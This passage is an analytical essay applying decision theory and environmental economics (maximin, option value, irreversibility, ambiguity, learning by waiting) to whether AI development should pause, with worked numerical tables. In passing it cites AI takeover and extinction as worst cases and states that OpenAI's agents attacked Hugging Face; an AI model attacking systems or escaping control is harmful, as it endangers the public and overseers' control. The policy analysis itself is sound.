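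Sunstein (2024) has since limited the exception, arguing in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that removing the worst case causes serious problems if it would impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits or create new uncertain dangers. He suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by eliminating it. Officials can often answer both questions without probabilities. For example, if a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, a ban would avoid the worst case, but few people would want one. If two options have about equally bad downsides and one has a far better upside, he would choose that one. Someone who thinks a world without advanced AI could end as badly as a world with it could therefore use his argument to support proceeding.

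### When the gains matter little

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He imagined a choice between two options with unknown odds. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and with the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second, as recommended by maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Gardiner kept Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He added a fourth, that the threat must be realistic.

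Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions because the climate is too complex to assign reliable probabilities to outcomes, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions is large but manageable for the world economy.

Reliable probabilities for AI are at least partly lacking. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give a range. If they could show that the danger was certainly below 1%, Gardiner's argument would be much weaker.

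The threat also has to be more than a fantasy. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that everyone who studies the principle seems to agree on this point alone. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. A survey can't show that a takeover is possible, and that attack was far from a takeover, but together they are enough to show that the threat is realistic. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome.

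The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein says removing the worst cases of AI would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. If he is right, AI differs from Gardiner's climate example, in which caution meant giving up little.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading of the condition, by the economist Jonathan Aldred, in which people care little for the gains if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Extinction might well be such an outcome. This reading would justify caution however large AI's benefits were, but it rests on a value judgment that Bostrom's patients would reject.

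A supporter of a pause can reply that it gives up much less than a permanent stop, 10 units in the running example rather than a possible 100. But the condition about gains refers to the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and a short pause guarantees very little. If people learn nothing from it and proceed anyway, the worst outcome is −410 instead of −400. A permanent stop guarantees a minimum of 0, if no other disaster is on the list, but gives up everything AI could offer. A shorter halt therefore meets the condition about gains better but gives less protection against the worst case.

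Sunstein also thinks Gardiner's principle risks being trivial. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, they obviously should, and they don't need a special principle to see that. The disputed cases are those where precaution requires substantial sacrifices, and in those cases people do care about the gains they would give up. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as another good case for precaution, and Jon Elster had earlier said the same of nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and he treats them as a warning.

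### Surprises that are mostly bad

Gardiner's principle still requires people to know what the worst outcome is. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) deal with dangers that people have not thought of. People cannot name the possibilities they are overlooking, but if they have often overlooked some in the past, they have reason to expect more. They may also know from experience that some choices, such as leaving things as they are, seldom lead to surprises.

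The argument for precaution applies when one option is well understood and the other depends heavily on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, a calculation that covers only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is, and precaution corrects for this bias.

They illustrate the argument with an official who has to approve or reject a project. The following numbers fit their model. The project brings a benefit of 20, and the official knows that there is an even chance of damage of 10. It looks worth +15 on average, so she approves it. She doesn't know that in one project in five, the possible damage is 200 instead of 10. A project of this hazardous kind is worth −80 on average, which brings the average value of approval across both kinds down to −4. A study costing 2 would have revealed which kind hers was.

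| What the official does | True average value |
|---|---|
| Approves without a study | −4 |
| Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Orders a study and approves only if it finds no hidden hazard | +10 |

Grant and Quiggin describe two forms of the principle. The strong form excludes any plan open to bad surprises if a secure option exists. It leads the official to reject the project, which is better than approving it blindly. But it also stops her from ordering the study, because she might pay for it and still have to reject the project, ending up at −2. The modified form permits a plan open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, so she can order the study and earn +10 on average. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one whenever such a fallback exists and a bad surprise is less likely than not.

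This also gives a practical reason for putting the burden of proof on developers. Suppose the developer receives the benefit of 20 and the public suffers the damage. If the regulator approves unstudied projects, no developer will pay for a study, since it can only produce grounds for rejection. If the regulator rejects all unstudied projects, a developer who expects a good result will do the study. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore produces information, and it does not imply that the project is probably dangerous.

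This argument is lopsided, and it applies well to AI companies, because they have the models, the money and a reason not to look too hard for dangers. But it supports requiring companies to test, which they might be able to do without pausing their work. Also, the official in Grant and Quiggin's model can order the study before the project begins, while some dangers of an AI system may not appear until someone has built it.

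They answer Sunstein by accepting that the principle may rule out everything if there is no secure option. Their argument also depends on surprises being mostly bad. They find this plausible for complex and fragile natural systems, where a careless change is more likely to do harm than good. The record of technology is more mixed. It includes bad surprises such as asbestos and good ones such as penicillin, and the disasters that many people expected from genetically modified crops have not happened.

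People who propose a project have already searched for its benefits, so any effects they missed are more likely to be drawbacks. This applies equally to AI companies and to people who propose a pause. Pause advocates have listed the time a pause would give safety researchers and governments, and the effects they missed may also be mostly bad.

### Harm that multiplies

Proceeding might still lead to larger bad surprises than pausing. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems behave like other complex systems, such as financial markets, in which many parts interact and small failures can spread. A defect in one widely used model can reach every product built on it. Models that write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code.

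Critics of the precautionary principle say that it fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up too much of what new technology offers. Kolt and colleagues reply that such a test can favor precaution when harm spreads exponentially. Suppose an infection doubles every week. A government that waits four weeks for better data faces 16 times as many cases, whereas a week of lockdown is about equally disruptive whenever it comes. The case for acting can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because by then it may be too late to act effectively.

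This is a good argument for acting on early warnings. The measures Kolt and colleagues have in mind would impose a fairly small burden, such as requiring extra safeguards when the first results of a safety test look bad. They also regard AI in closed settings as less dangerous than AI connected to power grids or markets, which suggests restricting where people use it before restricting how capable it becomes.

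The losses from a long pause may also multiply. If AI speeds up the research that produces better medicine and better AI, each year of delay holds back all the later progress that would have built on that year's work, and a rival that keeps going could extend its lead in the same way. The argument from exponential growth favors pausing only if the harm would grow faster than the lost benefits, or if people could recover those benefits later but could not undo the harm.

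### A weight for the unlisted state

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, November 2026) turns Grant and Quiggin's idea into a formula. Standard decision theory treats every state as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state *s* a weight μ(*s*) from 0 to 1, which measures how far it belongs on the list of possible states. They also add a residual state *r*, "none of the above", with its own weight μ(*r*).

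Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so someone can give the unlisted state more weight without giving any listed state less. A far-fetched scenario can also stay on the list with a small weight, which makes it harder for either side to win the argument under minimax regret just by adding another catastrophe.

Nobody can know what each option is worth in a state that nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski therefore ask only for limits on the difference between the options. Let *A* be the advantage of proceeding over stopping in the listed states:

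*A* = sum over *s* of μ(*s*)[*w*(proceed, *s*) − *w*(stop, *s*)].

Suppose *A* is positive, so that proceeding looks better on everything people have thought of. In the unlisted state, suppose stopping is better than proceeding by an amount between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. Then

- stopping is better if μ(*r*) × *L* is greater than *A*;
- proceeding is better if μ(*r*) × *U* is less than *A*;
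- otherwise there is no ranking.

In the running example, if someone gives the beneficial state a weight of 0.9 and the dangerous state a weight of 0.1, then *A* is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. The result depends on the limits.

| Advantage of stopping in the unlisted state | Proceeding is better | No ranking | Stopping is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 100 and 1,000 | μ(*r*) below 0.05 | μ(*r*) from 0.05 to 0.5 | μ(*r*) above 0.5 |
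| Between −1,000 and 1,000 | μ(*r*) below 0.05 | μ(*r*) of 0.05 or more | Never |
| Between −1,000 and −100 | Always | Never | Never |

In the first row, stopping is certain to be the better choice if something unforeseen happens, so a large enough weight on the unforeseen justifies stopping. In the second row, the surprise might be a disaster caused by AI or one that only AI could have prevented, so giving more weight to unknown unknowns removes the case for proceeding without ever creating a case for stopping. For someone who began by favoring a stop, it would remove the case for stopping without creating a case for proceeding. If *A* were −50, the same limits would leave her without a ranking once μ(*r*) reached 0.05.

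So the lower limit decides whether unknown unknowns can justify precaution under this rule. Dominitz and Manski assume this limit isn't negative when they illustrate the principle, as Grant and Quiggin's description of a safe option suggests. Even a limit of zero would not be enough here, because zero times any weight is still less than 50.

Minimax regret is more favorable to caution. Counting only the listed states, the largest weighted regret is 40 for proceeding and 90 for stopping, so the rule favors proceeding. With the limits in the first row, proceeding has a regret of 1,000 × μ(*r*) in the unlisted state, so the rule favors stopping once μ(*r*) is above 0.09 instead of 0.5. With the limits in the second row, both options have the same largest regret once μ(*r*) is above 0.09, so the rule favors neither.

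Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose even one weight for the unlisted state, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use such weights. Choosing the limits seems at least as hard. But the formula does show that a supporter of precaution must argue both that AI will surprise us and that pausing or stopping would leave us better off when it does.

### Is a paused world the familiar one?

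A supporter of pausing can say that people already know what it is like to live with today's AI, and that a pause adds no new kind of agent. A pause may cause political trouble, such as broken agreements and secret projects, but governments have dealt with that kind of trouble before, and it usually develops slowly enough for them to respond. More capable AI might come up with actions no person has thought of and take them faster than people could react. Natural surprises will continue during a pause, but most of them would have happened anyway, so they don't count against pausing.

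A supporter of proceeding can answer that nobody has ever lived in a world that stopped AI at this point. The companies already hold stronger models than they have released, and people would keep finding new uses for the existing ones. A worldwide halt would need an untested inspection system, perhaps with the surveillance that Hodak fears. If a government or company cheated, it would develop more capable AI in secret, and the world would face the same surprises with less warning. A natural surprise also counts against a pause if better AI would have helped people deal with it, as it might in a pandemic.

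Both cases are reasonable, but they describe different policies. If a company holds back its next model for six months, the world stays close to the one people know, and it is hard to think of a surprise that would make the delay disastrous. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, the lower limit is probably only slightly below zero. But the upper limit is small too, because six months of delay prevents few of the surprises that more capable AI might bring, unless people use the time to prepare for them. A worldwide ban lasting decades could prevent far more of them, but it would also be an unprecedented experiment. Keeping AI as it is would not be enough to make the ban safe, because the rest of the world would keep changing.

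## Irreversible choices and the value of keeping options open

Supporters of a pause often say that a government can pause AI and resume later, whereas one that proceeds may help to create something nobody can get rid of. Even people who have no idea how AI will turn out can find this persuasive. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out when such reasoning holds.

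### Developing land now or later

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) wrote the founding paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument, in which an owner can develop a tract of land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in the second period, developed or wild, but everyone will know when it starts.

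Let *B*₁(1) and *B*₁(0) be the benefits of developed and wild land in the first period. Let *B*₂(1, θ) and *B*₂(0, θ) be the benefits in the second, where θ stands for whatever people don't know yet. If the owner develops now, she can expect

*B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)].

If she preserves the land now and decides later with the facts in hand, she can expect

*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

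In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, she would settle her plan for the second period today, using averages. Preserving the land would then seem to be worth only

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

The second expression can't be smaller than the third, because someone who picks the better use in every case does at least as well as someone who must pick one use for all cases. The difference between them is the option value of preserving the land. Developing has no such value, since it leaves the owner nothing to decide later. The conventional method therefore undervalues only the reversible choice. Fisher says that generations of analysts, himself included, used it anyway. His result holds even if the owner isn't averse to risk.

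The OECD says that the value of keeping options open matters only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Someone who would learn nothing while waiting would gain nothing by postponing the decision.

### How much a pause has to teach

In the running example, proceeding corresponds to developing the land. It is worth +100 if AI is beneficial and −400 if it is dangerous. A pause lowers the payoff by 10 and has a probability *q* of revealing which it is.

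Suppose the probability of danger, *p*, is 10%, so that proceeding at once is worth 50. If *q* is 50%, people who pause learn the truth half the time. They then proceed only if AI is beneficial, which is worth 90 on average. The other half of the time they learn nothing and proceed anyway, which is worth 50. The average is 70, or 60 after subtracting the 10 lost by pausing, so pausing is better than proceeding at once. If *q* is only 20%, pausing is worth 48, and they should proceed at once.

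When *p* is below 20%, people who learn nothing will proceed, and a pause is worth

100 − 500*p* + 400*pq* − 10.

The term 400*pq* is the expected loss people avoid by stopping when the pause reveals that AI is dangerous. Pausing beats proceeding if this term is above 10, so *pq* must be above 2.5%. When *p* is above 20%, people who learn nothing will stop, and a pause is worth 100*q*(1 − *p*) − 10, so pausing beats stopping immediately if *q*(1 − *p*) is above 10%.

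| Probability of danger | Best choice without a pause | Chance of learning the truth that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Proceed | None is high enough |
| 5% | Proceed | Above 50% |
| 10% | Proceed | Above 25% |
| 20% | Either | Above 12.5% |
| 50% | Stop | Above 20% |
| 80% | Stop | Above 50% |
| 95% | Stop | None is high enough |

A pause is most useful to people who are undecided. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should proceed at once, and someone who puts it at 95% should stop permanently, because neither is likely enough to change their mind to justify waiting.

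If people learn nothing during a pause, it has no option value and only loses 10. This answers the objection that the same reasoning would have favored delaying the industrial revolution. Delay would have been worthwhile only if people in the 18th century could have learned something important by waiting and acted on it, which seems doubtful. But supporters of an AI pause then have to explain what people would learn this time.

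Having some option value is also not enough to justify a pause. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the corresponding rule for businesses, which is to invest only when deferring a project costs more than the expected information is worth. The term "option value" can hide this comparison because economists use it in two ways. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning for someone who has preserved the land, while a later version from the theory of investment measures the net value of preserving it. At *p* = 10% and *q* = 50%, the learning is worth 20 and the pause has a net value of 10. At *q* = 20%, the learning is still worth 8, but the pause has a net value of −2, so people should not pause even though pausing has option value in the first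 sense.

The formulas also imply that, for someone who would otherwise proceed, the size of AI's benefits doesn't affect whether a pause is worthwhile, because she gets them either way. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 100, *p* × *q* would still have to be above 2.5%. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) calls this kind of result a "bad-news principle", because only the possible bad news affects the decision. For someone who would otherwise stop, only the possible good news affects the decision, so the size of the disaster makes no difference.

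So to defeat the case for a pause, a supporter of proceeding has to show that a pause would destroy some of AI's benefits, not just that those benefits will be immense. If a pause destroyed a tenth of a gain of 1,000, the loss would be 100, and at *p* = 10% even a pause that was certain to reveal the truth would save only 40.

### A pause can be final too

Everything so far assumes that people can end a pause at any time and resume development where they stopped. But some effects of a pause may be permanent. People who die during the delay can't benefit from medicine that comes later, a rival may gain a lead it never loses, and governments may be unable or unwilling to lift a ban.

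Suppose that a pause might become permanent whatever people learn from it, and that a permanent pause is worth −10. At *p* = 10% and *q* = 50%, a temporary pause is worth 60 and proceeding is worth 50. If *k* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is worth 60(1 − *k*) − 10*k*, or 60 − 70*k*. Proceeding is therefore better when *k* is above one in seven, or about 14%.

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous people think AI is. With *q* still at 50%, the results are as follows.

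| Probability of danger | Best value without a pause | Value of a pause that ends | Highest acceptable chance that it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 75 | 0% |
| 10% | 50 | 60 | 14% |
| 15% | 25 | 45 | 36% |
| 20% | 0 | 30 | 75% |
| 30% | 0 | 25 | 71% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 60% |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% would lose a lot if a pause never ended, but someone who puts it at 30% would have stopped anyway, so a permanent pause would leave him only 10 units worse off than the policy he would otherwise have chosen. This helps explain why people who are equally unsure whether a pause would become permanent can disagree strongly about whether that matters.

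Deaths during a delay need different treatment. They are irreversible, but Pindyck points out that irreversibility changes a decision only when there is uncertainty. If people know roughly how many will die because of a pause, those deaths are part of the loss from pausing. Counting them in the 10 units and then adding a penalty for irreversibility would count them twice. The 10 units may well be too low, though. If 30 units were lost by pausing, *p* × *q* would have to be above 7.5%, so at *p* = 10% the pause would need more than a 75% chance of revealing the truth.

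### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Economists have studied this conflict most closely for pollution. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But there is also reason to wait, because a power company that installs expensive emissions-cutting equipment can't get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. Pindyck argues that conventional analysis leaves out both of these opposing effects.

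*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. About 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year, and the discount rate is 4%.

Adopting the policy at once has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so a conventional analysis would recommend it. But waiting ten years, then adopting it only if the damage is high, is worth $87 million more. If only 1% of the pollutant breaks down each year, adopting the policy at once is better than waiting by $162 million. In this model, the reversal is entirely due to the greater total damage done by a longer-lasting pollutant, though Pindyck attributes it to the damage being harder to undo.

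He then makes the damage more uncertain, at either $0 or $40 per ton, with the same average as before. Waiting becomes the better choice again, by $341 million, even when the pollutant breaks down slowly. If the damage turns out to be zero, society will regret having spent the $2 billion, and the wider range makes that regret greater.

"Waiting" in this example means continuing to pollute, so greater uncertainty favors carrying on, whereas greater uncertainty about Arrow and Fisher's land favors leaving it alone. People can describe AI either way. Waiting means pausing if the irreversible step is releasing a more powerful model, but it means letting development continue until there is better evidence if that step is imposing a worldwide ban. Both sides can apply the mathematics correctly, so option value favors neither until someone shows which step is harder to undo.

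The climate studies that Pindyck reviewed in 2006 did not settle which irreversibility was larger. In one, Charles Kolstad found that only the cost of equipment mattered, because the climate changed slowly enough for people to cut emissions a little more later if needed. Pindyck's own models, in which a single permanent cut in emissions has a large, unrecoverable cost, also favored waiting.

These studies left out catastrophes. In a model by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe can strike at any time and reduce welfare to zero forever. If its yearly probability is the same however much people pollute, they should pollute more now, because polluting less won't reduce the risk. If the probability rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. Tsur and Zemel studied a disaster that happens when pollution passes a critical level, and found that people should be very cautious if they don't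 know that level. Pindyck observed that such studies mostly assume the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. He concluded that research had not yet shown whether to act quickly or slowly.

### Which is harder to undo for AI

The difference between these climate models matches a disagreement about AI. If AI causes harm gradually and people can correct it, the situation resembles Kolstad's model, and they lose little by continuing because they can tighten controls later. If there is a level of capability beyond which people can't regain control, the situation resembles Tsur and Zemel's model, and not knowing where that level lies is a reason for caution. Anyone who relies on the second comparison has to give evidence that such a level exists, as well as pointing out that its location is unknown.

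In the running example, the first possibility means that people who proceed sometimes discover the danger in time and return to 0 instead of losing 400. At *p* = 10% and *q* = 50%, proceeding and pausing are both worth 70 if this happens in exactly half of the dangerous cases, and proceeding is better if it happens in more than half. A supporter of a pause therefore needs to believe that most serious failures of advanced AI would be permanent, as extinction and a lasting takeover would be.

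Those two outcomes are harder to undo than any ban. A ban lasts only while governments keep enforcing it, and later governments may want what AI offers. Katja Grace doubts, for similar reasons, that a world that stopped AI would stay stopped for very long. People who expect a short pause to become permanent need to explain why every government that could develop AI would keep refusing to, perhaps for centuries. A 50-year ban would be easier to explain, and for most people now alive it would be almost as bad as a permanent one.

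A pause that is easy to lift may also be easy to break. If one ambitious government could end it at any time, it is unlikely to last forever, but it may not last long enough for anyone to learn much from it. Supporters of a pause can't assume that governments will obey it strictly when describing its benefits, then assume that it will collapse easily when asked whether it might be permanent.

Proceeding looks less reversible than a short pause with a fixed end date if there is a serious chance of an AI failure nobody could recover from. The comparison is much closer for a halt that lasts until everyone is confident, because the losses from delay grow each year and nobody can say when the halt will end. Even a short pause could be the less reversible choice if it gave a dangerous rival a permanent lead.

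The timing of the irreversible step also matters. If people knew that the next generation of models was safe but the one after it might be dangerous, they could build the next generation and keep the option of pausing later. By pausing earlier, they would give up 10 units, perhaps unnecessarily. This is one reason to prepare for a pause without starting one, as the laboratory employees asked governments to do in July. This reason no longer holds if nobody can tell which generation is the last safe one.

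Both sides can make their own policy easier to reverse. A law can end a pause automatically unless legislators vote to extend it, which lowers the chance that it becomes permanent by accident. Developers can release a model in stages and keep it on their own computers so that they can withdraw it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, makes a similar point about companies that adopt AI. They give up less by adopting early if they build systems that let them replace the AI model, and a limited trial lets them learn before making the larger decision. Tewari, an investor, is concerned with the cost of installing outdated software, and none of this would help against an AI system that people could not switch off.

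### When expecting to learn makes people bolder

In Arrow and Fisher's example, a landowner who expects to learn more later should be more cautious now, because the owner must either develop the land or leave it, and developing affects the future only by removing a choice. This result is often summed up as a general rule, but the rule can fail in other cases. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general condition under which the rule holds. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate that condition and apply it to a substance that may turn out to be toxic.

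Their model has two periods. In the first, people decide how much of the substance to use, and in the second they suffer damage that depends on the total they have used in both. Before the second period, they may learn more from research about how toxic the substance is. Let *V*(*c*, *P*) be the value of the second period to people who used an amount *c* in the first and now hold beliefs *P* about the toxicity. Better research makes people use less now if the change in *V* from a slight increase in *c* is a concave function of *P*, a condition due to Epstein. This is because better research spreads out the beliefs people might end up with, which lowers the average value of a concave function. If the function is convex, better research makes people use more now.

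The condition is hard to interpret, so Gollier and colleagues worked out what it implies about people's preferences. They found two opposing effects. People who expect better information expect to make better decisions later and be better off, so they worry less about what they use today. But they will respond more strongly to what they learn, using a lot if the news is good and very little if it is bad. This makes their future more variable, which leads prudent people to use less today.

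For a utility function *v*, economists measure risk aversion by *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence by *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. (This *P* does not refer to the beliefs above.) Better research leads to less use now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. For the utility curves in Jones's model of AI and growth, this condition holds exactly when the curvature is below 1, and it is also enough to guarantee the result. At a curvature of exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. For some other utility functions, the condition guarantees the result only with further assumptions, such as that the risk has two possible outcomes.

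In one numerical example, the curvature parameter is 0.5, and research will shift the odds that a substance has high or low toxicity from 50:50 to 70:30 in one direction or the other. People who expect this research use 4 units of the substance in the first period, while people who expect to learn nothing use 10. If nobody can remove the substance from the environment, the figure falls from 10 to less than 2. When the parameter is 2, people who expect to learn more use more of the substance in the first period, unless being unable to remove it outweighs this effect.

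Ulph and Ulph found the same kind of problem in a simple model of global warming, where irreversibility can justify higher emissions today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favorable to caution. It argues that both the rule and Epstein's condition apply more widely than economists generally recognize. But it finds that the rule fails if people are very reluctant to trade consumption today for consumption later. In standard models this reluctance goes with high curvature, so the finding is consistent with Gollier and colleagues' result.

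High curvature thus affects the AI debate in two ways. Jones found that it makes people unwilling to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for greater wealth. In Gollier and colleagues' model, it can also make the prospect of better research a reason to use more of a suspect technology now. These findings are compatible, because someone can accept very little risk overall and still accept slightly more than she otherwise would when she expects good information soon.

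How far the second finding applies to AI depends on the decision. In the running example, the choice is between proceeding and not proceeding, and the danger comes all at once, so Arrow and Fisher's result holds. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits, in which the harm from a bad technology grows with its scale, is closer to the toxic substance example. Expecting to know more in two years is therefore a better reason to delay a single irreversible step than to slow AI down in general.

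### Ambiguity about acting and about waiting

These calculations use single numbers for *p* and *q*. If people have only ranges for these values and plan for the worst, ambiguity about AI's dangers counts against proceeding, and ambiguity about what people would learn from a pause counts against pausing. Economists have found both effects in business decisions.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) considers a company that owns a patent and can build a factory this year or next. The following numbers fit the model if we ignore interest. The factory costs 100. It earns 40 this year if the company builds it now, and next year it earns 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump. If the company waits, it will build only in a boom.

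If the chance of a boom is 50%, building now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 30, so the company should build. If the chance could be anything from 25% to 75% and the company plans for the worst, building now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 15, so it should wait. Ambiguity makes the patent less valuable whether the company builds now or waits, but it reduces the value of building now by more, because a company that has already built its factory has to keep it through a slump.

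A worked example in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) reaches the opposite result. An investor can buy into a project for 145. The project is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. Money one period later is worth only a fifth as much to her. Suppose the value has risen to 150. Investing now gives her a certain profit of 5. If she waits and the value rises again, to 225, she can make a profit of 80. At even odds, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8 to her, so she waits. If the chance of another rise might be only 25%, waiting is worth 4 at worst, and she invests at once.

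Miao and Wang explain the difference. Their investor knows what she will get once she invests, so ambiguity affects only the value of waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki's company still faces ambiguity after it has built the factory. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, by Izhakian and Yermack, provides some evidence of the pattern Miao and Wang describe. Executives whose companies had more volatile share prices held their stock options longer, but those who faced more ambiguity tended to exercise them early.

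The choice about AI involves both kinds of ambiguity. Suppose the best estimates are a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and a 35% chance that a pause would reveal whether it is. The table shows the lowest expected values when people are sure of these estimates, and when they think the first chance could be anywhere from 5% to 15% and the second anywhere from 20% to 50%.

| What people are unsure about | Proceeding | Pausing | Better choice |
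|---|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 50 | 54 | Pause |
| Only what a pause would teach | 50 | 48 | Proceed |
| Only how dangerous AI is | 25 | 36 | Pause |
| Both | 25 | 27 | Pause |

With these ranges, ambiguity about the danger has the larger effect. If the chance of learning the truth could be as low as 10%, the worst-case value of pausing in the last row would be 21, and proceeding would be better.

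People who already lean toward stopping for good must choose between stopping at once and pausing first. Miao and Wang show that a struggling company that is unsure of its prospects may leave its industry sooner, unless it is also unsure what it would earn elsewhere. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a pause might have as little as a 12% chance of revealing whether it is. If stopping is worth 0, pausing is worth −1.6 at worst, so people should stop at once. But if a world without more capable AI could be worth as little as −40, stopping at once is worth −40 at worst and pausing is worth about −38. They should then pause first, because they might still learn that AI is safe enough to build.

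## Learning by waiting and learning by using AI

The value of a pause depends on how people learn whether AI is dangerous. In learning by waiting, they find out as time passes, because researchers study the technology or its early effects become clear. In learning by doing, they find out only by building the technology or using it widely. The chance that a pause reveals whether AI is dangerous, *q*, may be high if people can learn by waiting, but it is zero if they can learn only by doing, in which case a pause only delays the discovery.

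### When waiting is enough

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If this disaster happens, every industry using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because more capable AI can also write more convincing disinformation.

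People in this model learn without using the technology. Each year that passes without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming, no matter how many industries have switched. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were. Then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In a numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

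An industry should switch as soon as

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back,

where η is the chance that it can't switch back. The right side shrinks as people grow more confident, and the left side grows as the new technology pulls ahead. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace.

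It would be natural to expect people to adopt a better technology sooner. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the industries using the new one could not switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula then gives these dates for two versions of the new technology:

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
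|---|---|---|
| First industries switch | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Share using it after 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| Every industry uses it | After 43 years | After 59 years |

A faster-growing technology overtakes the old one sooner, so the safest industries adopt it earlier. But the damage it could do also grows faster, which delays adoption in the rest. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and people will still get them if they start a little later.

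This result depends on the damage being larger than the output. In industries where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to switch sooner. The long timetable also depends on the new technology initially being no better than the old one. If it were twice as productive at the start and improved by 2.6% a year, about a quarter of industries should switch at once, and all of them should switch within 23 years.

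The model supports delaying the use of AI more than pausing its development. Its technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so people who wait get a better product. Halting frontier training would remove that advantage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough, because companies that bear only part of the damage would adopt it too quickly.

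### When harms appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), instead uses a model in which harms come to light only if people use AI, and wider use makes it more likely that someone notices them.

To see what difference this makes, we can split the running example into two equal periods. Using AI throughout the economy is now worth +50 in each period if AI is beneficial and −200 if it is dangerous, and partial use is worth a proportional amount. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%.

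If people can find out whether AI is dangerous only by using it, they can use it everywhere in the first period, which loses 12.5 on average, and continue only if it proves beneficial, which gains 37.5. Starting at once is therefore worth 25, compared with 0 for never using AI. But if people would find out by the end of the first period whether or not anyone used AI, they can wait, avoid the loss of 12.5 and still gain 37.5. The odds, the stakes and the wish to learn are the same in both cases, but people should start at once only if learning requires using AI.

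The next table gives the share of the economy that should use AI in the first period. If only use reveals the danger, the chance of discovering it equals the share that uses AI. If time reveals it, people are certain to know by the second period.

| Probability of danger | Only use reveals it, and people can stop | Only use reveals it, and use is permanent | Time reveals it, and people can stop | Time reveals it, and use is permanent |
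|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | 71% | All | None |
| 22% | All | 44% | None | None |
| 30% | All | None | None | None |
| 40% | None | None | None | None |

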